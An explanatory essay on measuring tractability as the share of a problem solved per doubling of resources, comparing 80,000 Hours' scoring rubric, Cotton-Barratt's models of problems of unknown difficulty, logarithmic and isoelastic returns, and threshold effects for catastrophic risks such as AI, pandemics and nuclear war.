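# Tractability as risk reduced per doubling of resources: AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate compared

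## What "risk reduced per doubling" means

Foundations, charities and career advisers sometimes compare problems as different as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and the dangers of artificial intelligence to decide where one more dollar or worker would do the most good. A common method is to assess separately how large a problem is, how much effort already goes into it, and how readily more effort would reduce it. The last of these is *tractability*, which can be quantified as the expected fraction, s, of a problem that doubling the resources devoted to it would solve. For a catastrophic risk, s is the expected share of the risk that doubling the money or labour would remove.

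An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Catastrophic risk* is a wider category that also includes disasters humanity could recover from.

### Three factors whose units cancel

The per-doubling definition comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by a nonprofit that advises people on careers. What 80,000 Hours wants to know is the good that an extra unit of resources would do. It considers that quantity too hard to estimate in one step, so it breaks it into factors:

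- *Scale* is the good that people would do by solving the whole problem. For a catastrophic risk, it is the probability removed times the harm averted.
- *Tractability*, which 80,000 Hours calls "solvability", is s.
- *Neglectedness* is how much one extra dollar or worker adds in proportion to the resources already there. If R stands for those resources, neglectedness is roughly 1/R.

Written with their units, the factors multiply like this:

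good done / extra worker = (good done / whole problem) × (fraction of problem / doubling) × (doublings / extra worker)

When the factors are multiplied, the units "problem" and "doubling" cancel, leaving good done per extra worker. Suppose that ending a disease would save a million years of healthy life, that doubling the effort would solve 10% of the problem, and that 100 people work on it now. Doubling the effort would take 100 more people and save 100,000 years of healthy life, or 1,000 years per extra worker.

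The fraction of risk reduced is an expected value, so 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it.

### From a rule of thumb to a percentage

People used the three factors for some time before anyone put a number on tractability. *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits the original version to Holden Karnofsky. He developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. GiveWell (2013) was looking for causes where philanthropists did unusually little relative to the importance and tractability of the problem. Staff would spend about 20 hours on a first look at each cause, asking what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was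 working on it. They expected the answers to involve judgement calls, and the method didn't require any multiplication.

Coefficient Giving still uses a qualitative version of tractability. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, the foundation says it now puts much more weight on importance than it once did and somewhat less on tractability, which it has found hard to judge over the medium term. A cause that looks hopeless can become tractable within a few years.

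The formal version comes from *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), in which Owen Cotton-Barratt wanted to value research on problems whose difficulty nobody could guess even to within a factor of ten. He let z be the total resources spent so far and B the benefit of having a solution one year sooner, and assumed that an extra dollar has a chance k/z of producing the solution, where k is a constant. The expected benefit of the dollar is therefore kB/z. Cotton-Barratt noticed that B corresponded to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. He had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model, and he took the match as some evidence that the model was robust. But he had assumed the 1/z, so the match supports the model only as far as that assumption holds. The larger gain was a numerical meaning for tractability, which had no obvious one before.

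In a later talk Cotton-Barratt (2016) restated the factors as derivatives. With V for value, F for the fraction of the problem solved and R for resources:

dV/dR = (dV/dF) × (dF / (dR/R)) × (1/R)

The middle term is what he calls an elasticity: the proportion of a solution that people get for a given proportional increase in work.

In February 2017, 80,000 Hours replaced its qualitative solvability score with the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve, and acknowledged Cotton-Barratt's help (80,000 Hours, 2017). It suggested that a doubling might cut the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, and by perhaps 1% where progress is slow. It conceded that the scores were still difficult to assign.

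The 2017 revision also changed what counts as a resource. 80,000 Hours now counts only *direct effort*, meaning work aimed deliberately at the problem, and leaves out work that helps by accident. Its usual example is ageing, where ordinary biomedical research probably accounts for most of the progress. Leaving that research out makes the problem look more neglected, but it also lowers s, because doubling a small direct effort adds little to the total effort. Suppose a problem receives $10 million of direct spending and $990 million of equally useful accidental spending, and doubling the whole billion would solve 10% of it. Doubling the direct part raises the total by only 1% and solves about 0.14% of the problem. That is 0.014% per million dollars, compared with 0.010% when the whole billion is counted. The two methods give similar results as long as each uses the same definition of effort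 for both R and s.

### What the formula takes for granted

The three-factor formula is true by definition. As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, it holds whatever curve connects resources to results, so it can't predict the results of future work without a further assumption. If scale and tractability stay constant as resources (R) grow, the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/R, and only a logarithmic curve has that property. People who quote one figure "per doubling" for a problem at every level of funding are therefore assuming *logarithmic returns*, where each doubling solves the same share of the original problem. There are theoretical arguments for this assumption.

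R also needs a definition, because "5% per doubling" could refer to doubling either the accumulated total or the current level of resources. In Cotton-Barratt's kB/z, z is an accumulated total, whereas 80,000 Hours counts yearly spending or current staff. A field that has spent $10 million a year for ten years could double its yearly budget with another $10 million, but it would need another $100 million to double its total.

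Multiplying averages can also mislead. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of a coin toss that assigns you one of two puzzles, one almost impossible with a $1,000 prize and the other trivially easy with a $1 prize. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about one half, so the product suggests that an attempt is worth about $250. It is actually worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the almost impossible puzzle. (The essay gives these figures as $5,000.50 and roughly $2,500, an arithmetic error that does not affect the argument.) Anyone who thinks a risk is largest in the cases where it is hardest to reduce therefore has to estimate scale and tractability together.

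### Scores, and why people add them

The raw quantities differ so much between problems that 80,000 Hours converts them into points. It puts yearly spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a gap of more than a thousandfold. Two extra points on any factor mean a factor of ten. The rubric for risks looks like this, with scale measured by the extinction risk that solving the problem would remove:

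| Score | Scale: extinction risk removed | Neglectedness: yearly direct spending, or full-time staff | Solvability: share solved by a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less, or 1 person at most | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million, or 10 people | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million, or 100 people | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million, or 1,000 people | 10% |
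| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion, or 10,000 people | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion, or 100,000 people | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion, or 1 million people | 0.01% |

The points are logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms: log(ABC) = log A + log B + log C. Adding the three scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the three factors.

Suppose solving a problem would remove 10 percentage points of extinction risk (scale 16), doubling the effort on it would solve 1% of it (solvability 4), and 1,000 people work on it full time (neglectedness 6). These scores sum to 26. Calculated directly, the doubling would reduce the probability of extinction by 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. It would take 1,000 more workers, so each would reduce the probability by one-millionth, or 0.0001 percentage points.

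80,000 Hours publishes a table for turning sums back into effects, which allows a check. In that table a total of 28 means that one extra person reduces existential risk by 0.001%, and a total of 24 means 0.00001%. A total of 26 lies midway, one factor of ten below 28, so it should mean 0.0001%. It does. In general, a total of S corresponds to a reduction of 10^((S − 38)/2) per worker, and every risk figure in the published table fits that formula. (The rubric speaks of extinction and the conversion table of existential risk, a slightly wider category.)

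80,000 Hours advises against relying on these absolute figures, which it calls extremely approximate, and prefers to compare totals. When two problems differ by four points or more, a factor of 100, it is reasonably confident that the higher-scoring one is better to work on. It treats a gap of three or less as a close call. A tenfold mistake about solvability shifts a total by two points, so it can create or erase a gap that 80,000 Hours already regards as too close to settle.

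### "The problem" or "the remaining problem"

The 80,000 Hours guide defines solvability in two ways. Near the top, it is the fraction of "the problem" that doubling resources would solve. In the section on scoring, it is the fraction of "the remaining problem". The rubric again uses "the problem".

On the first wording returns are logarithmic. If R₀ is today's level of resources and F the fraction of today's problem solved by the time resources reach R, then

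F = s × log₂(R/R₀)

The second wording describes *constant-proportion returns*, where each doubling removes the same share of whatever is left:

F = 1 − (1 − s)^log₂(R/R₀)

With s at 10%, the two formulas give:

| Doublings | Resources compared with today | Solved, logarithmic | Solved, constant-proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 8 times | 30% | 27% |
| 5 | 32 times | 50% | 41% |
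| 10 | 1,024 times | 100% | 65% |

The choice of wording doesn't affect a decision about the next doubling, as long as "the problem" means the problem as it stands today. If it means the problem before anyone began work, and half is already gone, 10% of the remainder is only 5% of the original. The gap between the two formulas over ten doublings is also smaller when s is small. At 1% per doubling, they give 10.0% and 9.6%.

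Neither curve fits risk reduction perfectly. Logarithmic returns at 10% per doubling bring the risk to zero at the tenth doubling and below zero at the eleventh, so the formula needs a stopping point. They also imply that progress against the remaining risk gets steadily easier, since the first doubling removes a tenth of what remains, the sixth a fifth, and the tenth all of it. Constant-proportion returns avoid both problems, but they never bring the risk to zero.

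Both shapes appear in Cotton-Barratt's work on problems of unknown difficulty. If the effort needed to solve a problem is equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lower and an upper limit, each doubling of effort between those limits adds the same amount to the chance of success. If the required effort instead follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit, each doubling cuts the chance that the problem is still unsolved by the same proportion.

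### What the next dollar is worth

Dividing s by R gives the average share of the problem that each unit of resources solves over a doubling. Under logarithmic returns, early units solve more than later ones, so the next unit solves more than this average. The slope of s × log₂(R) is s/(R × ln 2). Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the next dollar or worker solves about 1.44 s/R of the problem. By the end of the doubling, resources have grown from R to 2R, and the last unit solves half as much, about 0.72 s/R.

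In the worked example, one-millionth is the average for the 1,000 new workers, and the first removes about 1.44 millionths. The published conversion table uses averages. Using the first worker's figure instead would raise a problem's score by about a third of a point on the 80,000 Hours scale, but this difference cancels out when comparing two problems that both have logarithmic returns. Constant-proportion returns give nearly the same multiplier, 1.45 when s is 1% and 1.52 when s is 10%.

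The factor matters more when converting between sources. Cotton-Barratt's k uses natural logarithms, so k equals 1.44 s. In his nuclear fusion example, he supposed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion if fusion worked, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so k is 0.5/4.6, or about 0.109, and the expected benefit is 0.109 × 1,000/5, or about $22 for every dollar spent. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so the same assumptions give a 7.5% chance of success per doubling. Mistaking 0.109 for the per-doubling figure would overstate tractability by 44%.

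### Relative and absolute reductions

A *relative* reduction is a share of the existing risk, and an *absolute* reduction is a number of percentage points. If a risk is 10% and doubling the effort against it would remove 1% of that risk, the risk would fall to 9.9%. The relative reduction is 1% and the absolute reduction is 0.1 percentage points. Someone who reads "a 1% reduction" as one percentage point will think the risk falls to 9%, a reduction ten times larger than the true one.

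In the three-factor formula, s is always relative, and the size of the risk enters through scale. The opposite mistake is to put the absolute figure, 0.1%, in the solvability column. That counts the size of the risk twice and here understates the value of an extra worker by a factor of ten.

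## Why each doubling might solve a similar share of a problem

Most of the theory behind logarithmic returns comes from essays that Cotton-Barratt collected and summarised in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014). He gives two arguments for logarithmic returns, one based on how little people know about the difficulty of a single problem and the other on how widely difficulty varies within a field.

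### One problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or settle the Goldbach conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but people could estimate the cost fairly well. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, also by Cotton-Barratt, deals with tasks like fusion, which have no close precedents and need to be done only once.

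He assumes that each such problem is completely solved once total spending reaches a threshold, D, and not solved at all before then. In hindsight, a graph of success against resources would show a single step. But nobody knows in advance where the step is, so the expected chance of success rises gradually with spending.

To calculate how fast it rises, suppose that D lies somewhere between a lower limit x and an upper limit y, and that every tenfold range between them is equally likely to contain it. D is then as likely to fall between $1 million and $10 million as between $1 billion and $10 billion. Statisticians call this a *log-uniform* distribution, because the logarithm of D is spread evenly. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is the share of the logarithmic distance already covered:

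chance of success by z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Doubling z adds log 2 to the numerator, whatever z was before. In base ten, log 2 is about 0.30, and log(y/x) is the number of orders of magnitude between the limits. If n stands for that number,

chance of success per doubling = 0.30 / n

If the limits are $1 million and $10 billion, they are four factors of ten apart (n = 4), and each doubling solves about 7.5% of the problem. Going from $2 million to $4 million solves the same share as going from $2 billion to $4 billion.

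Real beliefs don't have the sharp edges of the log-uniform model. Cotton-Barratt defends the model by arguing that a person who is unsure even of the order of magnitude must have a broad, fairly smooth distribution, which will be roughly flat in the middle. In his example, the flat version is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. He also suggests testing for this kind of ignorance by checking that no tenfold range holds more than 30% of the probability. To pass this test, the log-uniform model needs at least 3.3 orders of magnitude between its limits, which caps the value of a doubling at about 9% before any work has begun.

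### After some failure

Most problems that people compare have already received resources without being solved. If spending z has not solved a problem, D must be larger than z, and the remaining possible values become proportionally more likely. The chance that the next doubling succeeds is then 0.30 divided by the number of orders of magnitude between z and y. In the example, two orders of magnitude remain after $100 million has been spent without success, so the next doubling has a 15% chance of success. After $1 billion, one order of magnitude remains and the chance is 30%.

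Repeated failure makes a problem look more tractable, which seems backwards. This happens because we assume that success is certain by the time spending reaches y, so each failure brings the guaranteed solution closer.

A Pareto distribution removes the upper limit. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used one in *Predicting AGI* for the time until researchers have a clear path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They justified it partly by Laplace's rule of succession. In its simplest form, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n straight failures, which makes the chance of at least one success in the next n attempts about one half. Other Pareto distributions can give lower chances. The chance of success in the next doubling is 1 − 2^(−α), where α sets how thin the tail is. This is 50% when α is 1 and 7.5% when α is about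 0.11. The chance stays the same after further failures, but it depends entirely on α, and Cotton-Barratt sees no way to derive α from first principles. He thinks a plausible upper limit is easier to judge.

Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applies the same kind of update. It starts from a prior distribution over how much effort artificial general intelligence might take, measured in time, researchers or computing power, and then conditions on nobody having built it by the end of 2020.

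Both the log-uniform and the Pareto model treat the problem as solvable. When a reader asked how long to practise a spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked, Cotton-Barratt replied that the model gives the chance of success only if success is possible. If p is the probability that the problem is solvable, the value of working on it is p times what it would otherwise be:

s = 0.30 p / n

Here n is the number of orders of magnitude still ahead. Failure now brings y closer, which raises s, but also lowers p, which reduces s. Suppose p starts at 50% with four orders of magnitude to cover, so s is 3.8%. After two of the four have passed without success, p has fallen to one third, and s has risen to a third of 15%, or 5%. This rise is much smaller than it would be if success were certain.

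### What a 1% rating implies

People who rate a problem's tractability rarely explain what they believe about its difficulty. The formula allows a reader to work backwards from the rating:

| Orders of magnitude still ahead | Certainly solvable | 50% likely to be solvable | 10% likely to be solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 2 | 15% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 3.8% | 0.75% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 0.38% |
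| 30 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

If a problem is certainly solvable, a rating of 1% per doubling requires about 30 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the resources needed to solve it. For a field that has spent $1 million, the upper limit would be 10^36 dollars, and the world economy produces only about 10^14 dollars a year. People who give a 1% rating probably don't mean that. With a more reasonable four orders of magnitude, the same rating implies only about a 13% chance that the problem is solvable.

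Success may also be out of reach for now. Cotton-Barratt multiplies his tractability term by a correction factor, θ, for cases where the log-uniform model fits badly. Tractability is close to zero for a perpetual motion machine because p is tiny, and for sending people to other stars because of θ, since that may be possible but the next doubling won't achieve it. Where a problem might be easy and is probably soluble, tractability depends only on the logarithm, which he thinks can hardly change the answer by more than a factor of ten or so. He concluded that tractability may matter less than scale and neglectedness. His own examples fall within a narrow range. A one-half chance of success within a thousandfold increase in resources works out at 5% per doubling, and a two-thirds chance within a hundredfold increase at 10%.

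Catastrophic risks are seldom all-or-nothing problems, but the formula is still useful if p is the share of the risk that the effort in question could ever remove. Someone who rates a risk at 1% may believe that charities and researchers could affect about an eighth of it, and that the rest is beyond their influence. Stating that share makes their view much easier to discuss than a bare percentage would.

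### Many problems in one field

The single-problem model yields a smooth curve only as an expectation. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt asks when the actual results of work in a whole field would follow a logarithm. He has in mind research fields mainly, but also areas such as lobbying for a series of related policies. Each problem in the field has a difficulty and a benefit, and he makes three assumptions about them:

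- The difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- Harder problems are neither more nor less valuable than easy ones on average.
- No single problem is worth far more than the next most valuable.

Each tenfold band of difficulty contains a similar number of problems, so solving a whole band yields a similar total benefit but costs ten times as much as solving the band below. If people start with the easiest problems, multiplying spending by a given factor therefore adds a similar benefit each time, which means returns are logarithmic.

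People don't always work in that order. With perfect knowledge, they would start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost. Those ratios also span several orders of magnitude, so the same argument gives roughly logarithmic returns over some middle range. If they knew nothing about the problems, they might divide their resources equally among all the unsolved ones. Cotton-Barratt expects real fields to fall between these extremes.

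He tested the case of equal division in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of resources and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before, up to 125 units for the hardest. (He gives the total as 2,484 units, which seems to omit the last problem. The full sum is about 2,610.) The same set-up gives these results:

| Total resources | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, equal division |
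|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |

Each doubling solves 13 or 14 problems if the easiest are solved first, which is the best possible order because all the benefits are equal. The formula for a single problem gives the same answer, because the difficulties span 2.1 orders of magnitude and 0.30 divided by 2.1 is about 14%.

When resources are divided equally among the unsolved problems, each doubling solves more problems than the last, because solved problems drop out and the remaining ones receive a larger share. Returns therefore diminish more slowly than they would if they were logarithmic. With logarithmic returns, going from 1,000 units to 2,000 would halve the value of an extra unit, but in the spreadsheet that value falls by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems, spread over twice as many orders of magnitude,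 it falls by a factor of 1.9, which is close to halving. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this distortion occurs much in practice, since researchers in a growing field usually find new questions faster than they answer old ones.

He expects the approximation to fail near the beginning and end of a field. For work on catastrophic risks, the third assumption is probably the least likely to hold. If one result would be worth more than everything else in the field combined, progress will come mostly in one jump, and the single-problem model fits better.

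### Evidence from science and medicine

If resources grow exponentially, they double at regular intervals, so logarithmic returns would produce the same amount of progress every year, which is a testable pattern. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries accumulated at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, and inferred a law of logarithmic returns. He later named it after the historian Edward Gibbon in *Epistemetrics*. Cotton-Barratt says he reached his prediction before he knew of Rescher's work, which makes the agreement a little more impressive than a curve fitted afterwards.

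Roland Wagner-Döbler tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001). He compared the number of people in a discipline with the number of first-rate contributors, and the law held except in the early phases. In those phases, output grew more like the square root of effort, so each doubling added about 1.4 times as much as the one before. The relation also fluctuated strongly over time. The shape of the curve depends on what counts as output, since he found constant or even increasing returns in mathematics when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors.

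Cotton-Barratt's main example outside pure science is drug development, where the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly while resources have grown exponentially. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell reports that approvals per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell roughly a hundredfold over the decades to 2010. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) describes a similar pattern in crop yields and other measurable technologies, where progress has been steady while the number of researchers has grown fast.

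These histories are weaker evidence than they look. Logarithmic returns would produce a constant number of approvals each year, but the same would happen if extra money made no difference and something else, such as the capacity of regulators, set the pace. The two explanations imply different outcomes if spending stopped growing, but spending always grows in these records, so they can't show which explanation is right. Cotton-Barratt himself says it is unclear whether drug approvals stagnated only because researchers had already found the easy drugs. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of a new drug at over $3.5 billion after five decades of falling efficiency, but also finds a recent stabilisation. If the cost per drug stopped rising for good, approvals would grow in proportion to spending and returns would no longer be logarithmic.

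Whether progress looks linear also depends on the units. Crop yields that rise 1% a year grow exponentially, and they look linear only if progress means percentage change. Progress against pandemics or AI risk has no comparable agreed unit.

Cotton-Barratt shows how the law turns a historical trend into a per-doubling figure. He supposes that investment in medical research grows by 3% a year and that healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade as a result. At 3% growth a doubling takes about 23 years, so it buys roughly 14 months of healthy life. If better incomes or sanitation produced half the gain, the true figure would be 7 months. (He also derives falling production costs, known as experience curves, from the law, with some extra assumptions.)

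### Kwa's hundredfold range

In the 80,000 Hours rubric, solvability runs from 0.01% to 100% per doubling of resources, a 10,000-fold range. Thomas Kwa argued in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) that the real range is much narrower. He was responding to a common exchange in debates about priorities, in which one person says problem A is 300 times larger than problem B and another replies that B may be 100 times more tractable, so the two roughly balance.

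Kwa assumes logarithmic returns, with a baseline 10% chance of solving a problem per doubling of resources. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and important problems that easy rarely stay unsolved. A problem ten times less tractable would gain only 1% per doubling, so reaching a 10% chance would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thinks that humanity would do far better than that with 1,000 times the resources, even at founding a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Most problems should therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling.

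He allows for exceptions. A solution may be physically impossible, or nobody may have a plan of attack, and both may be true of teleportation. Returns may also be far from logarithmic. For example, paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish removes about the same amount per dollar until the pile is gone. Returns can also depart from the logarithmic pattern when people know how hard a task is or when it must be finished.

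A reader on the EA Forum accused Kwa of assuming his conclusion. Kwa answered that he was assuming only that tractability doesn't change much with neglectedness, and that the conclusion followed. That answer is incomplete, because logarithmic returns keep s constant as a problem receives more resources, but s could still be 10% for one problem and 0.001% for another. The limit on differences between problems comes from a separate premise, that a thousandfold increase in resources would very probably achieve more than a tenth of the task. Kwa supports this premise with examples, but anyone applying the hundredfold range to a particular risk needs to defend the premise for that risk.

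Another commenter considered two problems of the same scale where an extra dollar does equal good, although one has received 1,000 times fewer resources. Since scale, neglectedness and tractability multiply to the same value for both, the more neglected problem must be 1,000 times less tractable. (The commenter mistakenly wrote "higher".) A hundredfold limit on differences in tractability implies that such pairs hardly ever occur. The commenter also noted that people can change a problem's tractability by redrawing its boundaries.

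Another commenter, who liked the argument, described the logarithmic model as essentially "an ignorance prior", a starting belief for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Yet anyone could see that going from $100 billion to $200 billion would give an appreciable chance of developing one and distributing it to billions of people, while going from $1 million to $2 million would not. People who understand a problem well can put s far above or below Kwa's range.

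How much knowledge that takes is debatable. In the comments, one reader compared humanity to a high-school student facing mathematics problems that take from 10 to 100,000 hours. Another supposed that the student had already spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty without success, and thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, even if it looked very hard. If difficulty is log-uniform over the first reader's range, three orders of magnitude remain after 100 hours of failure, and the next doubling has a 10% chance of success. A chance below 1% requires specific evidence that the student is stuck. Someone replied that the 100 fruitless hours could be such evidence, since a student who can't get hints or learn new material may already have tried every tool available. The last commenter accepted that some kinds of problem fall below 1%, but thought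 a whole research field was less likely to get stuck in this way than a lone student.

The most practical objection for small fields is that extreme neglect is often a sign that extra money would be hard to use. Rules on foreign funding might block a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China. A commenter who had studied adaptation to extreme heat couldn't recommend it to donors because no organisation was working on it. The formula also breaks down as resources approach zero, because the value of an extra dollar grows without limit. Cotton-Barratt's lower limit, x, prevents this. Below x, another dollar has no chance of completing the solution, so its value would have to come from attracting later money.

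Extra work can also do harm, which the threshold model doesn't account for. One commenter cited Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, as saying that almost all the interventions he looks at in that area are as likely to be net negative as net positive. Where good and bad effects nearly cancel, the expected share of the problem solved per doubling can be far below 1%, even if the problem is solvable.

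### Isoelastic returns

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an EA Forum post, starts from the opportunities available to a funder instead of the difficulty of problems. Returns are *isoelastic* when a given percentage increase in spending always reduces the value of the next dollar by the same percentage:

value of the next dollar ∝ R^(−η)

The parameter η (eta) sets how fast returns diminish. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1, which means the value of the next dollar halves each time resources double.

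Suppose a funder takes the most cost-effective opportunities first, and cost-effectiveness follows a Pareto distribution. The total amount the funder can spend on opportunities better than some level q is then proportional to q^(−α), so after the funder has spent R, the best remaining opportunities have cost-effectiveness proportional to R^(−1/α). This is an isoelastic curve with η = 1/α. When mediocre opportunities far outnumber excellent ones, α is large, η is small, and returns diminish slowly.

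According to the post, Coefficient Giving used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's grants in 2021. By default, though, it treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic and cites Cotton-Barratt's theory to justify this, so its default is not independent support for the theory.

For other values of η, each doubling adds 2^(1 − η) times as much as the previous one. If η is 0.375, it adds about 1.5 times as much. Wagner-Döbler's square-root law for young disciplines corresponds to an η of 0.5. If η is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and the total approaches an upper limit.

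In the comments on the post, Cotton-Barratt at first thought that he and the author had assumed different distributions. The author replied that converting the 100-problem spreadsheet into opportunities per dollar gives a Pareto distribution with α equal to 1, which should produce logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt agreed, but still preferred the log-uniform model for the difficulty of research breakthroughs. He thought something like the Pareto model might suit funding opportunities, because donors can always find more mediocre research to fund. The author didn't claim to know which distributions hold in real life.

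How much neglectedness should count depends heavily on η. With logarithmic returns (η = 1), the next dollar does 1,000 times as much good at one point on a returns curve as at a point with 1,000 times the resources. With an η of 0.375, it does only about 13 times as much.

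## Deadlines, thresholds and lumpy returns

Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess when someone knows little about a problem's difficulty and has no deadline for solving it. People often know more than that about a catastrophic risk. They may know the minimum resources a solution requires, what counts as success, or roughly how much time is left, and any of these can put the value of a doubling far outside the usual range.

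### A known minimum cost

One example in the comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* is the COVID-19 vaccine. Doubling a budget of $1 million would have achieved almost nothing, because everybody knew that delivering the vaccine to billions of people would cost far more than $2 million, even though nobody knew how hard it would be to invent.

The Global Priorities Project describes the general case as a task of unknown difficulty combined with a predictable one. Suppose the predictable part needs 1,000 units of resources, and the resources needed for the unknown part are log-uniformly distributed between 1 and 10,000 units. Doubling the total from 500 units to 1,000 adds nothing to the chance of success. Doubling it again to 2,000 adds 75 percentage points, because the 1,000 units left for the unknown part cover three of the four orders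 of magnitude in its range. The next doubling adds 12 points, and the one after that 9.

A known limit on the resources needed has the opposite effect. Suppose a slow but dependable method would need 100,000 units of resources, and there is an even chance of a shortcut that could need anywhere from 10 to 100,000. Each doubling adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of success until the last one, from 50,000 to 100,000, which adds about 54.

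Early money can also attract later money, which might restore something like logarithmic returns in expectation. The commenter who gave the vaccine example thought this mattered little for COVID-19, since far more than $2 million was coming whatever the first donors did. But someone who gave $1 million in early 2020 was therefore adding to a total that governments would soon raise into the billions, so the gift's value depended on the resources the problem would eventually receive rather than the much smaller amount already spent.

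### All-or-nothing outcomes

Some work has little value until it is complete. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* contrasts cash transfers to very poor people, where each 1% of progress adds about the same value, with building a railway, where nearly all the value comes from completing the final stretch. Railway builders know the cost to within a factor of two or three, but Fermat could not have known whether a proof of his last theorem would take another six months or more than three centuries.

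A treaty can have the same all-or-nothing character. Imagine one that takes effect only after 50 countries ratify it, so that 49 ratifications bring few of the benefits. Campaigners expect to have spent $20 million by the deadline for ratification, and they think the sum they need could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. An extra $5 million raises the chance of success by

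log(25/20) / log(1,000) = 3.2 percentage points

An analyst who assumed the cost was exactly $22 million would conclude that the extra money was certain to make the difference, while one who assumed $100 million would conclude that it was useless. The essay warns mainly about the first mistake, which it says is probably common in arguments for joining a "final push" on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). In a comment, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a single estimate can also make useful work look hopeless. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism", which means expecting that one's own contribution probably won't decide the outcome, but working on the problem anyway if the small chance of deciding it justifies the effort.

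### When uncertainty smooths the curve

The usual reply to worries about thresholds, as in the treaty example, is that uncertainty about the cost makes the expected curve smooth. This helps less when the range of possible costs is narrow. If campaigners know that the treaty will cost between $50 million and $100 million, the expected curve is still smooth between those limits, but doubling the budget from $25 million to $50 million achieves nothing, and doubling it again guarantees success. A single figure for s is useful only when the plausible costs span several orders of magnitude and the problem's likely total funding falls well inside that range.

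Uncertainty about other people's spending can also smooth the returns when the cost itself is well known. Suppose a vaccine programme needs exactly $50 billion, and the rest of the world might contribute anything from $5 billion to $500 billion, again with each tenfold range equally likely. An extra $1 billion then has about a 0.4% chance of completing the programme's funding. A sole funder gets no such smoothing, because nobody else is contributing. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes a person with a fixed budget who only cares about finishing one project. Given two projects with the same expected cost, just within the budget, that person should choose the one with the more predictable cost.

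Timing can also smooth the returns to work on an all-or-nothing problem. As Cotton-Barratt noted in his comment, extra work often brings forward a solution that would have arrived eventually anyway. If each year with a solution is worth about the same, even a small speed-up has some value. The exception is a problem that people must solve by a particular time, such as building a safeguard before a dangerous technology arrives. Even then, if nobody knows when the technology will arrive, finishing a month earlier slightly raises the chance of finishing in time.

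### Increasing returns in very small fields

The value of the next dollar can also rise as a field grows. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) describes looking into the welfare of baitfish, fish bred to stock lakes and rivers, and rodents fed to pet snakes. Seemingly nobody was working on these problems, which he first saw as an advantage. He later decided it was also a drawback, because whoever starts must gather the basic knowledge, build an organisation made up entirely of beginners, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Funding for a suicide hotline faces few of these obstacles because experienced staff and established organisations already exist.

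In the comments, saulius quoted the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks returns follow an S-curve, increasing at first and diminishing later. MacAskill said that if people suddenly noticed the risks of AI and nobody had studied them, they wouldn't know what to do. He thought war between great powers might be just as important, but the field of AI risk had already done its early groundwork, which was a reason to keep investing in it.

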